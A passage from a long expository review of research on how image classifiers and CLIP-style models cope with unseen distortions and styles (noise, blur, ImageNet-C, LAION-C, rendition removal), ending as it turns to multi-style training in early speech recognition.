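Other experiments confirm that networks don't rank noises the way people do. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared 20 people with eight standard networks on two kinds of noise. One varied independently from pixel to pixel, and the other formed cloudy patches. They measured the share of signal in the picture, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), at which accuracy reached 50%. People needed 0.255 with the independent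 noise and 0.315 with the patchy noise. The networks needed more signal than people with both, but the independent noise was harder for them, at 0.535 compared with 0.446 for the patchy noise. Jang and colleagues had expected independent noise to be easier, since local averaging removes it, and concluded that the standard networks fail to pool information over larger areas.

After training on clean pictures and both kinds of noise, the network VGG-19 needed less signal to recognise images than any of the 20 people. Like people, it did better with independent noise than with the other kind. Its training carried over to other distortions "to some extent", a less negative result than the one from 2018.

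The kind of noise matters even for networks that weren't trained on noise. *HOLE*, a 2025 study of networks' internal representations, tested a ResNet-50 on small pictures in ten classes. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 89.5% on clean pictures to 76.0% with uniform noise and to 10.0%, which is chance, with salt-and-pepper noise. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost 3 points with uniform noise and 34 points with salt-and-pepper noise. The noises weren't matched in strength, so the size of the difference means little, but both networks clearly lost more accuracy with salt-and-pepper noise.

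Similarity in a network's internal representation may predict performance on an unseen distortion better than similarity to the eye. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that a measure of perceptual similarity between the training distortions and the test distortion strongly predicted error. Adding distortions helped when it made even a small part of the training data resemble the test images. On this account, mixing distortions works by raising the chance that some training images are close enough to the test images, and none were close enough for the two left-out noises.

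### Blur, noise and a network that picks the specialist

A year before the ResNet-50 experiments, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, compared specialists with a mixed network on noise and blur, which are nearly opposite distortions because noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. They started from VGG16 networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Half the pictures in each training batch stayed clean. The other half had noise for one specialist and blur for the other, at random strengths. For the mixed network, a quarter of the batch had noise and a quarter had blur.

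Dodge and Karam trained neural classifiers on every distortion but one, using four collections of photographs. The scores below are for 50 ImageNet categories. Each is an accuracy averaged over all strengths of a distortion, from none to severe, so 1.00 would mean no errors at any strength.

| Fine-tuned on | Noise test | Blur test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Noise | 0.77 | 0.30 |
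| Blur | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Noise and blur | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Specialist picked by a small network | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Weighted blend of specialists | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Training on one distortion barely helped with the other, as in the later study. The mixed network matched the specialised network on noise and scored 0.04 lower on blur, and never more than 0.05 lower on the other three collections. Dodge and Karam used only noise and blur, so their mixed network was never tested on an unseen condition, and the experiment measures only the loss from mixing.

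To remedy that loss, they kept the specialists and added a small gating network that uses the picture to set the weight of each specialist's answer. They first worked out the best weights for each kind and strength of distortion on a separate set of pictures, then trained the gating network to predict those weights from the picture alone. It has about 98,500 parameters, compared with 135 million for each specialist. The best weights were nearly equal for mild distortion but favoured the matching specialist when distortion was severe. The blend scored higher than the single mixed network on all four collections.

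Three full networks need three times the storage of one, so Dodge and Karam also tried sharing layers between them. Keeping separate early layers for each distortion and sharing the later ones matched or beat the full blend with about 40% of its parameters. Sharing the early layers and separating the later ones saved a similar amount but worked much worse. Most of the adaptation to a distortion therefore seems to be needed in the early layers, before the network has identified the objects in the picture.

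A gating network doesn't solve the problem of unseen conditions because, like the nearest-specialist rule in the sensor example, it can only send a new distortion to specialists trained on something else. In the 2018 results, the best of the eight other specialists scored 10.2% on uniform noise, so even choosing the best one would have been no better than using the mixed network.

Training transfers better between distortions of the same family. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that fine-tuning on out-of-focus blur clearly improved accuracy on blur from a shaking camera, and vice versa. Training on camera shake also improved accuracy on straight-line motion blur, but training on out-of-focus blur slightly reduced it. Training mostly on a kind of blur known in advance brought a marginal improvement, smaller than the loss on the kinds dropped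 from training. For related conditions like these, training on a mix is the better choice unless the engineer is sure which blur will occur.

### Newer networks

In the closest recent counterpart, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer that Google had trained on millions of pictures. They used 10,000 pictures with either blur or noise, at three strengths. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. Noise training also improved accuracy on noisy pictures. Neither kind of training made much difference to accuracy on the other distortion or on clean pictures.

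Training still did not transfer between blur and noise in the fine-tuned transformers, even though they had a different design and much more initial training data. The ResNet-50 noise specialists of 2018 were close to chance on clean photographs, but the transformers kept their ordinary accuracy. They had already learnt from clean pictures before the fine-tuning, which was short, and Gao and colleagues found that it hardly changed their internal representations.

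Gao and colleagues did not train a copy on many distortions with one left out, so their study has no figures comparable to the 11% and 14%. Two other 2026 papers, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, use specialised and mixed networks like those from 2018, but to compare their mistakes with people's. The human advantage that motivated the original study has since shrunk. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from synthetic distortions, the best models match or beat people on pictures that are probably unlike any they trained on.

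## Image recognition trained on noise of one strength

In the 2018 experiments, training on one kind of noise did not improve accuracy on another. Rusak and colleagues argued that the noise had been too strong. They fine-tuned a network on less damaging noise, and it improved on other kinds of noise and on blurred and pixelated pictures. Their best result with ordinary noise came from training on a single strength. On distortions other than noise, that network was more accurate than one trained on a mixture of strengths.

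### The ImageNet-C test

The test pictures came from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), partly to stop researchers from picking the distortions that made their method look best. They applied 15 types of distortion, or corruptions, to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five severities. The four groups are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Gaussian noise adds a random amount from a bell curve to every pixel, and impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise.

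Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by dividing its error on each type of corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the 15 ratios. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scores 76.7%, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its accuracy, averaged over all types and severities, is 39.2%, compared with 76.1% on clean pictures. The network has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which is much harder than choosing among the 16 categories of the 2018 study.

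The benchmark's rules discourage training on any of its 15 distortion types, so that they stay unseen, but allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Gaussian noise is one of the 15, so Rusak and colleagues also report the average over the 12 types that aren't noise. That average is the fairer measure of performance on unseen conditions.

### One strength against several

Rusak and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further until it stopped improving. They added Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch and left the other half clean. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained some networks with one fixed strength and others with a strength drawn at random for each picture from a set, such as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the five strengths of Gaussian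 noise in ImageNet-C.

The preprint of the same paper, *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions by playing the Game of Noise* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020), also gives the accuracy for each type of distortion. The group averages below (accuracy in per cent) come from those rounded scores, so they can be off by a few tenths of a point.

| Training data | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | The 12 types without noise |
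|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.1 | 26.7 | 35.3 | 46.3 | 45.5 | 42.3 |
| Clean and strengths 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 65.3 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 45.2 |
| Clean and strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |

Training with noise barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures and improved it on distortions that look nothing like noise. If the network trained at strength 0.5 counts as the specialist, the gain from mixing on the 12 types is 45.2 − 47.1 = −1.9 points. The single-strength network did better on nine of the 12, the same on brightness and slightly worse on fog and contrast. The remaining gap is unknown because measuring it would require a specialist trained on the target distortions, such as blur or fog.

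The network trained on the mixture did about seven points better on noise. Its training included the exact noise strengths used in the Gaussian test, so that test's conditions were not new to it.

Both networks also improved on impulse noise, from 24% to 64% for the mixture and 57% for the single strength. Noise training had brought no such benefit in 2018. The strongest uniform noise then had a standard deviation of 0.52, about the same as the 0.5 used here, but the 2018 pictures had low contrast, so the noise was more than three times as strong relative to the picture. The 2018 networks also started from random parameters, which may have hurt, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results that way than with fine-tuning. They didn't test how much of the difference either factor explains.

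### What each mixture contained

Half of the "single-strength" network's training pictures were clean, so it isn't strictly a specialist, and the experiment compares a mixture of two conditions with a mixture of six. Clean training pictures seem to matter. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added noise to every training picture, with a strength drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.2% to 74.3%.

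The mixture in the table also had weaker noise, with an average strength of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.38, so it differed from the single-strength recipe in strength as well as variety. From those numbers alone, one could argue that the mixture lost only because it never included the best strength.

A figure in the conference version of the paper partly addresses this with two more mixtures, one that adds strength 0.5 to the set and one that adds 0.5 and 0.6. The paper plots their accuracy without giving the numbers, and concludes that drawing from a set of strengths is "detrimental" on the distortions that aren't noise. But these two mixtures had average strengths of only 0.25 and 0.30. With six strengths and half of the pictures clean, one picture in 12 had noise of strength 0.5, compared with one in two for the single-strength network. A mixture centred on 0.5, say from 0.4 to 0.6, would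 have been a better test of whether variety itself does harm.

The comparison also slightly favours the single strength of 0.5, because Rusak and colleagues chose it from nine values by its score on ImageNet-C itself, while they tried only three mixtures. The bias is probably small, because strengths near 0.5 do almost as well, and accuracy on a distorted set of handwritten digits also peaked at around 0.5.

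InceptionV3 has been trained with both a range of noise strengths and a single strength, with the same maximum of 0.4. Nic Ford and colleagues put noise on every picture, at strengths between 0 and 0.4, and average accuracy on the 12 types without noise rose 4.0 points, from 39.4% to 43.4%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a single strength of 0.4, leaving half of the pictures clean, and accuracy on the same types rose 4.9 points, from 42.0% to 46.9%. The two recipes differ in more than the range of strengths, but the 0.9-point difference between the gains suggests that the advantage of a single strength is modest.

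Training on a mixture of noise strengths helps a network cope with a range of noise. Rusak and colleagues added more and more noise to each test picture until the network got it wrong, then recorded the size of the noise, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The median size was 39 for the original network, 75 for the network trained on a single strength and 130 for the one trained on the mixture. Uniform noise gave nearly identical figures, so the benefit of training on Gaussian noise carried over to it.

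Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 has a size of about 135. The single-strength network therefore typically failed at little more than half the noise it had trained on. It may have failed to interpolate because it had seen only clean pictures and very noisy ones, like the sensor rule that was right at both training offsets but wrong between them.

### Noise designed by a second network

Rusak and colleagues then trained the classifier against a second, much smaller network that generates the noise, a method they call adversarial noise training. The generator turns random numbers into noise for each pixel, independently of the neighbouring pixels. It learns to make the classifier fail, while the classifier learns to label the noisy pictures correctly. They scale the noise to the size of Gaussian noise at strength 0.5. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and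 20% gets noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier stays robust to them. A fresh generator regularly replaces the old one.

Training on noise from the generators raised accuracy on the 12 types without noise to 47.7%, 0.6 points higher than training on noise of a single strength. Accuracy on all 15 types was 51.1%, compared with 49.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures was 76.0%. The generators settled on different kinds of noise during training, so this too is a form of mixed training, with many kinds of noise at one size. The variety seems to help, since accuracy on the 12 types fell to 46.5% without the noise from earlier generators.

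The gain was much larger on noise built to fool the classifier. The median size of noise needed to make the classifier fail was 16 for the original network, 24 after training on a mixture of strengths, 32 after training on a single strength and 95 after adversarial noise training.

Mixing different kinds of change worked better than either way of training with Gaussian noise. A network trained with AugMix, which randomly combines simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours, scored 50.4% on the 12 types and 77.5% on clean pictures. The result for noise strengths therefore doesn't apply to variety in general, because five strengths of Gaussian noise are variations on one condition and don't do much to prepare a network for blur.

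### Similarity between training and test

AugMix may owe part of its score to overlap with the test. Its training leaves out the 15 test distortions, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one change it does use, reducing the number of colours, makes a picture look much like one after heavy JPEG compression, which is among the 15. Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie examined this kind of overlap in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

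They described each picture by the values in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary pictures. For every distortion, they averaged the change in those values over 100 pictures. Two distortions count as similar if they change the values in a similar way. To compare a training recipe with a test distortion, they drew 100,000 random examples from the recipe and measured the distance from the test distortion to the closest one.

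They used the closest example instead of the average because of a small experiment with mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. This weakens the idea that the noise mixtures did worse only because they contained too few pictures at strength 0.5, although the small experiment included the test distortion in the training data.

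Mintun and colleagues then built 512 training recipes from every combination of nine simple operations, five geometric and four that change colours. They trained a network with each recipe on small pictures in ten classes and tested it on the 15 distortions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both ranked the recipes identically. Brightness was one of the exceptions. The measure also detected some less obvious resemblances, such as the one between motion blur and overlaid shifted copies of a picture. Recipes that included shifting did better on motion blur.

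If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on distortions unlike the original 15. To test this, the team made 30 new distortions and chose the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, adjusting their severity so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both sets. The table shows the error in per cent, so lower is better.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the ten dissimilar distortions |
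|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |

Adversarial noise training cut the error by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.8 points on the new set. Training with patches of Gaussian noise cut it by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which uses a wider range of operations, cut it by 8.9 and 5.3 points. Five networks that don't rely mainly on altered training pictures showed no consistent drop, so the new set isn't simply harder. But the new set has only ten distortions, and without two of them the error with noise patches would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

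Similarity also helps to explain why leaving out one distortion can be harmless in one study and disastrous in another. Yin and colleagues repeated the all-but-one experiment on the small ten-class pictures, holding out each of 13 distortions in turn and training on the other 12 at the same severity. Average accuracy on the held-out distortion was 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for a network trained only on clean pictures. For impulse noise, the figures were 90.2% and 54.3%. The training pool usually contained a distortion similar to the missing one, such as speckle noise when shot noise was missing. In the 2018 study, the other noise in the pool was apparently not similar enough.

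### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues had a different explanation for which distortions benefit from noise training. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so the noise mostly damages fine detail. Many kinds of blur also change fine detail, but fog and changes in contrast mainly alter the broad patterns.

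A network trained on clean pictures relies heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that a network could correctly classify more than half of ImageNet images from high-frequency detail that people can barely see. Training with noise makes that detail unreliable, so the network shifts towards broad patterns. It should then do better on distortions that damage fine detail and worse on those that alter broad patterns.

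The scores of their ResNet-50, trained on noise of strengths between 0 and 0.4, mostly fit this account. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise and from 41.9% to 52.2% on frosted-glass blur, but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. Average accuracy over the 12 distortions they tested rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from the three kinds of noise. The average over the other nine rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%, because losses on some offset most of the gains on others. Rusak and colleagues' recipes lost much less on fog, two points at most, perhaps because half of their training pictures were clean.

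Yin and colleagues tested the account more directly with noise restricted to certain frequencies. On the small ten-class pictures with very low-frequency noise, a network trained on clean data made less than half as many errors as one trained with Gaussian noise. Under high-frequency noise, the network trained with Gaussian noise did far better.

Matching the frequencies of an expected distortion isn't enough when choosing training noise. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns carry so much of the information in photographs.

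Yin and colleagues suggested more varied training. AutoAugment, a mixture of picture operations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean pictures, averaged 86% accuracy on the distorted ten-class pictures, compared with 83% for training with Gaussian noise and 77% for ordinary training. It beat ordinary training on all but one of the 15 distortions, even after Yin and colleagues removed the operations that also appear in the test.

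### Distorted pictures in 2025 and 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that altering the training pictures is still the main way to make networks cope with distortion. It also found that features which withstand distortion become scarcer in deeper layers. Testing has become stricter. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the original distortions and ones dissimilar to them, and its comparison method, which uses patches of noise, excludes every noise type in the test sets.

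Fine-tuning a large model pretrained on a very large dataset has become an alternative. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) states that the 2018 finding about unseen distortions still holds, but that this fine-tuning can improve robustness substantially.

Noise remains difficult even for these models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested versions of CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web, on the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C and the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning. Only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across the versions. Gaussian noise had a visible effect from the third of the five severity levels, and shot noise from the fourth. The benchmark leaves out the fifth because the distortion at that level often hides the object. Much of ImageNet-C may no longer be an unseen condition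 for a model trained on web pictures, since many of those are blurred or compressed.

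## Image models trained on web-scale data

The mixed networks in the distortion experiments were trained on set proportions, such as half clean pictures and half noisy ones. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million pictures and their captions taken from the web, holds photographs, sketches, collages and pictures of text in proportions that nobody chose. Training on it is mixed training on a very large scale, but working out the gain from mixing or the remaining gap requires knowing which conditions the collection contains.

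Most of the research on this question uses CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and OpenAI trained them to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the categories. It did far better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising drawings and other unusual pictures of familiar objects. CLIP either learned from the variety of web images to cope with conditions it had never seen, or had already seen those conditions in training.

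### Distortions that the web already contains

Fanfei Li and colleagues, who built *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen conditions. They searched the LAION pictures for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures for all four distortion groups. The search shows that such pictures exist in LAION, but not how common they are or whether they are as badly distorted as the test pictures.

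The team therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour. Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short line segments, and Glitched shifts parts of it sideways and separates the colours. Geometric Shapes covers the picture with figures, and Stickers covers it with scraps of other photographs. Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

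To check that these pictures are further from the training data, they measured the Fréchet Inception Distance. This method runs two sets of pictures through a network, summarises each set by the average and spread of the network's internal values, and calculates the distance between the summaries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that the new pictures are less typical of the web, but weaker evidence that they are absent from it. A few thousand photo mosaics among 400 million pictures would hardly change the average, but they could still matter, since Mintun and colleagues found that even a very small share of impulse noise in training kept the error on that noise low.

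Li and colleagues also point out that the new distortions are harder for models. But this could be because the distortions are unfamiliar or because they destroy too much of the picture. At the highest of the five intensities, for example, the stickers hide about 92% of the object.

### Models against people

The test has 273 pictures in each of 16 everyday categories. Li and colleagues ran 58 models on it and compared them with 19 students, who sat in a darkened cabin and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The students practised on other distortions first, so the test distortions were new to them too. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. The best model in it is EVA, a large vision transformer. The last two columns are for ViT-H, another vision transformer, which was trained on two billion captioned web pictures and then on ImageNet.

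| Distortion | Best person | EVA | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

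Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the first column combines results from several people. The average person scored 47.0%. In the 2018 experiments, networks scored close to chance on noise they hadn't trained on, so this is a large change. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet still scores only 19.9% on the new test.

It's less clear that web data caused the change. EVA was trained on about 30 million pictures, far fewer than ViT-H, by filling in hidden patches of each picture. This is reasonable practice for recognising the partly covered objects in Stickers, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason for the high scores on covered objects. BEiT v2, which was also trained to fill in hidden patches but only on ImageNet pictures, reached 43.8% on Stickers, well above ViT-H's 24.6%. But it reached only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so this training method doesn't fully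 explain the high scores.

The models also outperform people without recognising objects the way people do. Li and colleagues compared which pictures the models and people got wrong, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical mistakes, and the values stayed below about 0.45. They suspect that the models recognise heavily covered objects partly from the background still visible. This cue can fail in another condition where the background is missing or misleading.

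### How much accuracy was attainable

The last column for ViT-H shows results for something close to a target specialist. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the new distortions, which raised average accuracy by about 30 points. The gain was largest for Stickers (42.8 points) and Vertical Lines (42.4), and smallest for Luminance Checkerboard (9.6). At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those pictures still held plenty of information that the web-trained model couldn't use. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

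The fine-tuned model trained on all six distortions together, so it isn't a true target specialist. Six separate specialists might have scored higher, which would make the gaps larger. But Li and colleagues think the model probably learned tricks specific to these distortions, and they regard its scores as a ceiling that no normally trained model should be expected to reach.

ViT-H generalises, scoring 57.3% where guessing would give 6.25%, but it falls far short of what was attainable. These scores don't measure how well it would have done without the web pictures. Finding that out would require a model trained with part of its training pool removed.

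### Removing near-copies of the test pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training pictures most similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. Their main test was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. About 3.1% of these sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training pictures. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION-400M and 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

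For every test sketch, researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They deleted every picture more similar to the sketch than that one from a 200-million-picture version of LAION. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a pool no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Training on this pool instead of the full set lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%.

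On this evidence, near-copies explained about 5 points of CLIP's lead. The paper attributes the other 30 to the scale and diversity of the data. It also acknowledges a weakness in the method. Deleting sketches of dogs because they resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other things in the training data, so the sketch style was still a training condition.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, much of the same team closed that loophole and reached a different conclusion. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The pool they had cleaned for the 2023 experiment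 was still at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million pictures.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million pictures, with and without renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained pictures of the wrong kind. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
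| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained only on photographs scored 23 points lower on renditions than a model whose training data included 13 million of them, and the second model scored only 0.7 points lower on photographs. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the photo-only model's score on most rendition tests stayed at around 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. The paper concludes that web-scale training gives only an "illusion" of generalising to new domains.

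This is strong evidence against the 2023 explanation, as the paper states, but the evidence is narrower than the word "illusion" suggests. The photo-only pool excluded every rendition, so the model trained on one broad condition. The experiment therefore compares a specialist with a model that has trained on the test condition. It does not test the case that matters most for mixed training, a varied pool that lacks only the style used in the test.

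### Every style but one

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested that missing case on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles of the same categories. The training sets were of comparable size. The table gives accuracy on sketches, in per cent.

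| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and every other style except sketches | 30.1 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3 |

Mixing gained 10.6 points and left a gap of 14.2, so it recovered a little over 40% of what the photo specialist lost. Both sides of the dispute are partly right, since CLIP learned something from clip art and paintings that carried over to sketches, but having sketches in the training data helped more.

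The result depended heavily on the style. The models failed on doodles even when trained on every other style. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the doodles sharing too few visual features with the other pictures. Training on some styles greatly improved accuracy on another style, while training on others slightly reduced it.

Partial exposure to a condition could also lower accuracy. Adding sketches of some of DomainNet's categories, but not of the tested ones, reduced it from 30.1% to 28.1%. The team suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the categories it had seen sketched. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. An engineer who can collect only a few categories in a new condition should therefore check accuracy on the others separately.

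### Testing a model whose training data is fixed

Retraining a large model without one style is too expensive for most researchers. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead tried to make an already trained CLIP model forget DomainNet pictures. They trained it until its internal values for those pictures resembled its values for random noise, while also training it on captioned web pictures to try to preserve its other abilities. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, though the training on web pictures alone accounted for 1.4 points of the drop.

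Forgetting reduced the model's accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%, but on ImageNet-Sketch only from 32.3% to 30.7%, so the model had not forgotten sketches in general. It also lost 5.4 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The method gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on familiar conditions, but it can't replace training a model without them.

A similar picture in the pool doesn't guarantee success either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found the most similar LAION picture for each test picture, but this similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after a model had been fine-tuned on other styles. How closely CLIP had matched the picture to its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-matched pictures and almost perfect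 for the best-matched ones. This is partly circular, because CLIP classifies by that same match, but it does show that fine-tuning on several styles rarely led to correct classification of pictures that the original model had learned badly. Measuring the match doesn't require access to the training data.

*OODBench* (2026) points out that the makers of most leading models that handle both images and text keep their training data private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a test condition was absent from those models' training data.

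### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on ImageNet-C have kept improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 for its image model, which Meta trained without captions, and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a strong model trained with captions. Training with captions therefore isn't necessary for coping with the distortions in ImageNet-C.

The LAION-C paper reports scores for two general-purpose models, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), both from 2024 and long out of date. The test is still used for other purposes. For example, *Back to Source* (2026) uses its distortions to evaluate methods that adapt a model while it is running.

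Newer models still lose accuracy on some ImageNet-C distortions, perhaps because web pictures include them too rarely or too mildly to prepare a model for them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of models that answer questions about pictures (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) with 49 kinds of change. Even mild frosted-glass blur, one of the ImageNet-C distortions, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average on a test of visual questions. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changes such as enlarging the picture or stretching it elastically, and elastic stretching is also in ImageNet-C. How bad a picture looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy the models lost.

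Models trained on web-scale data are also less accurate on familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to add details to simple captions, so that "a photo of a dragonfly" might also include a pond, some tiny planets and a porcelain teacup. They generated images from these captions and discarded any in which an object detector couldn't find the original object. Accuracy fell by about 45%, and models trained on web data were also affected. The team kept the images that were hardest for a ResNet-50, so the figure applies to deliberately difficult cases, not to unusual photographs in general.

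## Speech recognition trained on many kinds of recording

Speech researchers were mixing conditions in their training data decades before OpenAI trained CLIP. In 1985 Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began work on a speech recogniser for fighter pilots, whose hands and eyes are usually busy. *Robust Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Weinstein, Paul and Lippmann, 1990) describes the difficulties. Noise and headphones make people speak louder and change how their voice sounds, which is known as the Lombard effect. Fear and a heavy workload also change the voice, and the changes differ from person to person. The training data could not include the most important condition, pilots under real stress, because recordings of it are very hard to collect.

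An early test separated two effects of cockpit noise, which gets into the recording and also changes the speaker's voice. One person in a helmet and face mask spoke words in simulated aircraft noise of up to 115 decibels. The microphone cancelled most of the noise, so even at the loudest level the recorded speech was 23 decibels stronger than the noise. A recogniser trained on the same person's speech without the noise still made many errors, while one trained on recordings from several noise levels did well. Weinstein and colleagues concluded that the altered voice did more harm than the noise in the recording. One speaker is weak evidence, but the result suggests a weakness in the many later studies that add noise to existing recordings, because added noise doesn't change the voice.

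### Multi-style training

The Lincoln recogniser was a hidden Markov model, not a neural network. It represented each word as a chain of states, each with a bell-shaped distribution over the sound measurements it produced. Training estimated those distributions from examples of the word. The recogniser picked the word whose chain gave a new recording the highest probability.

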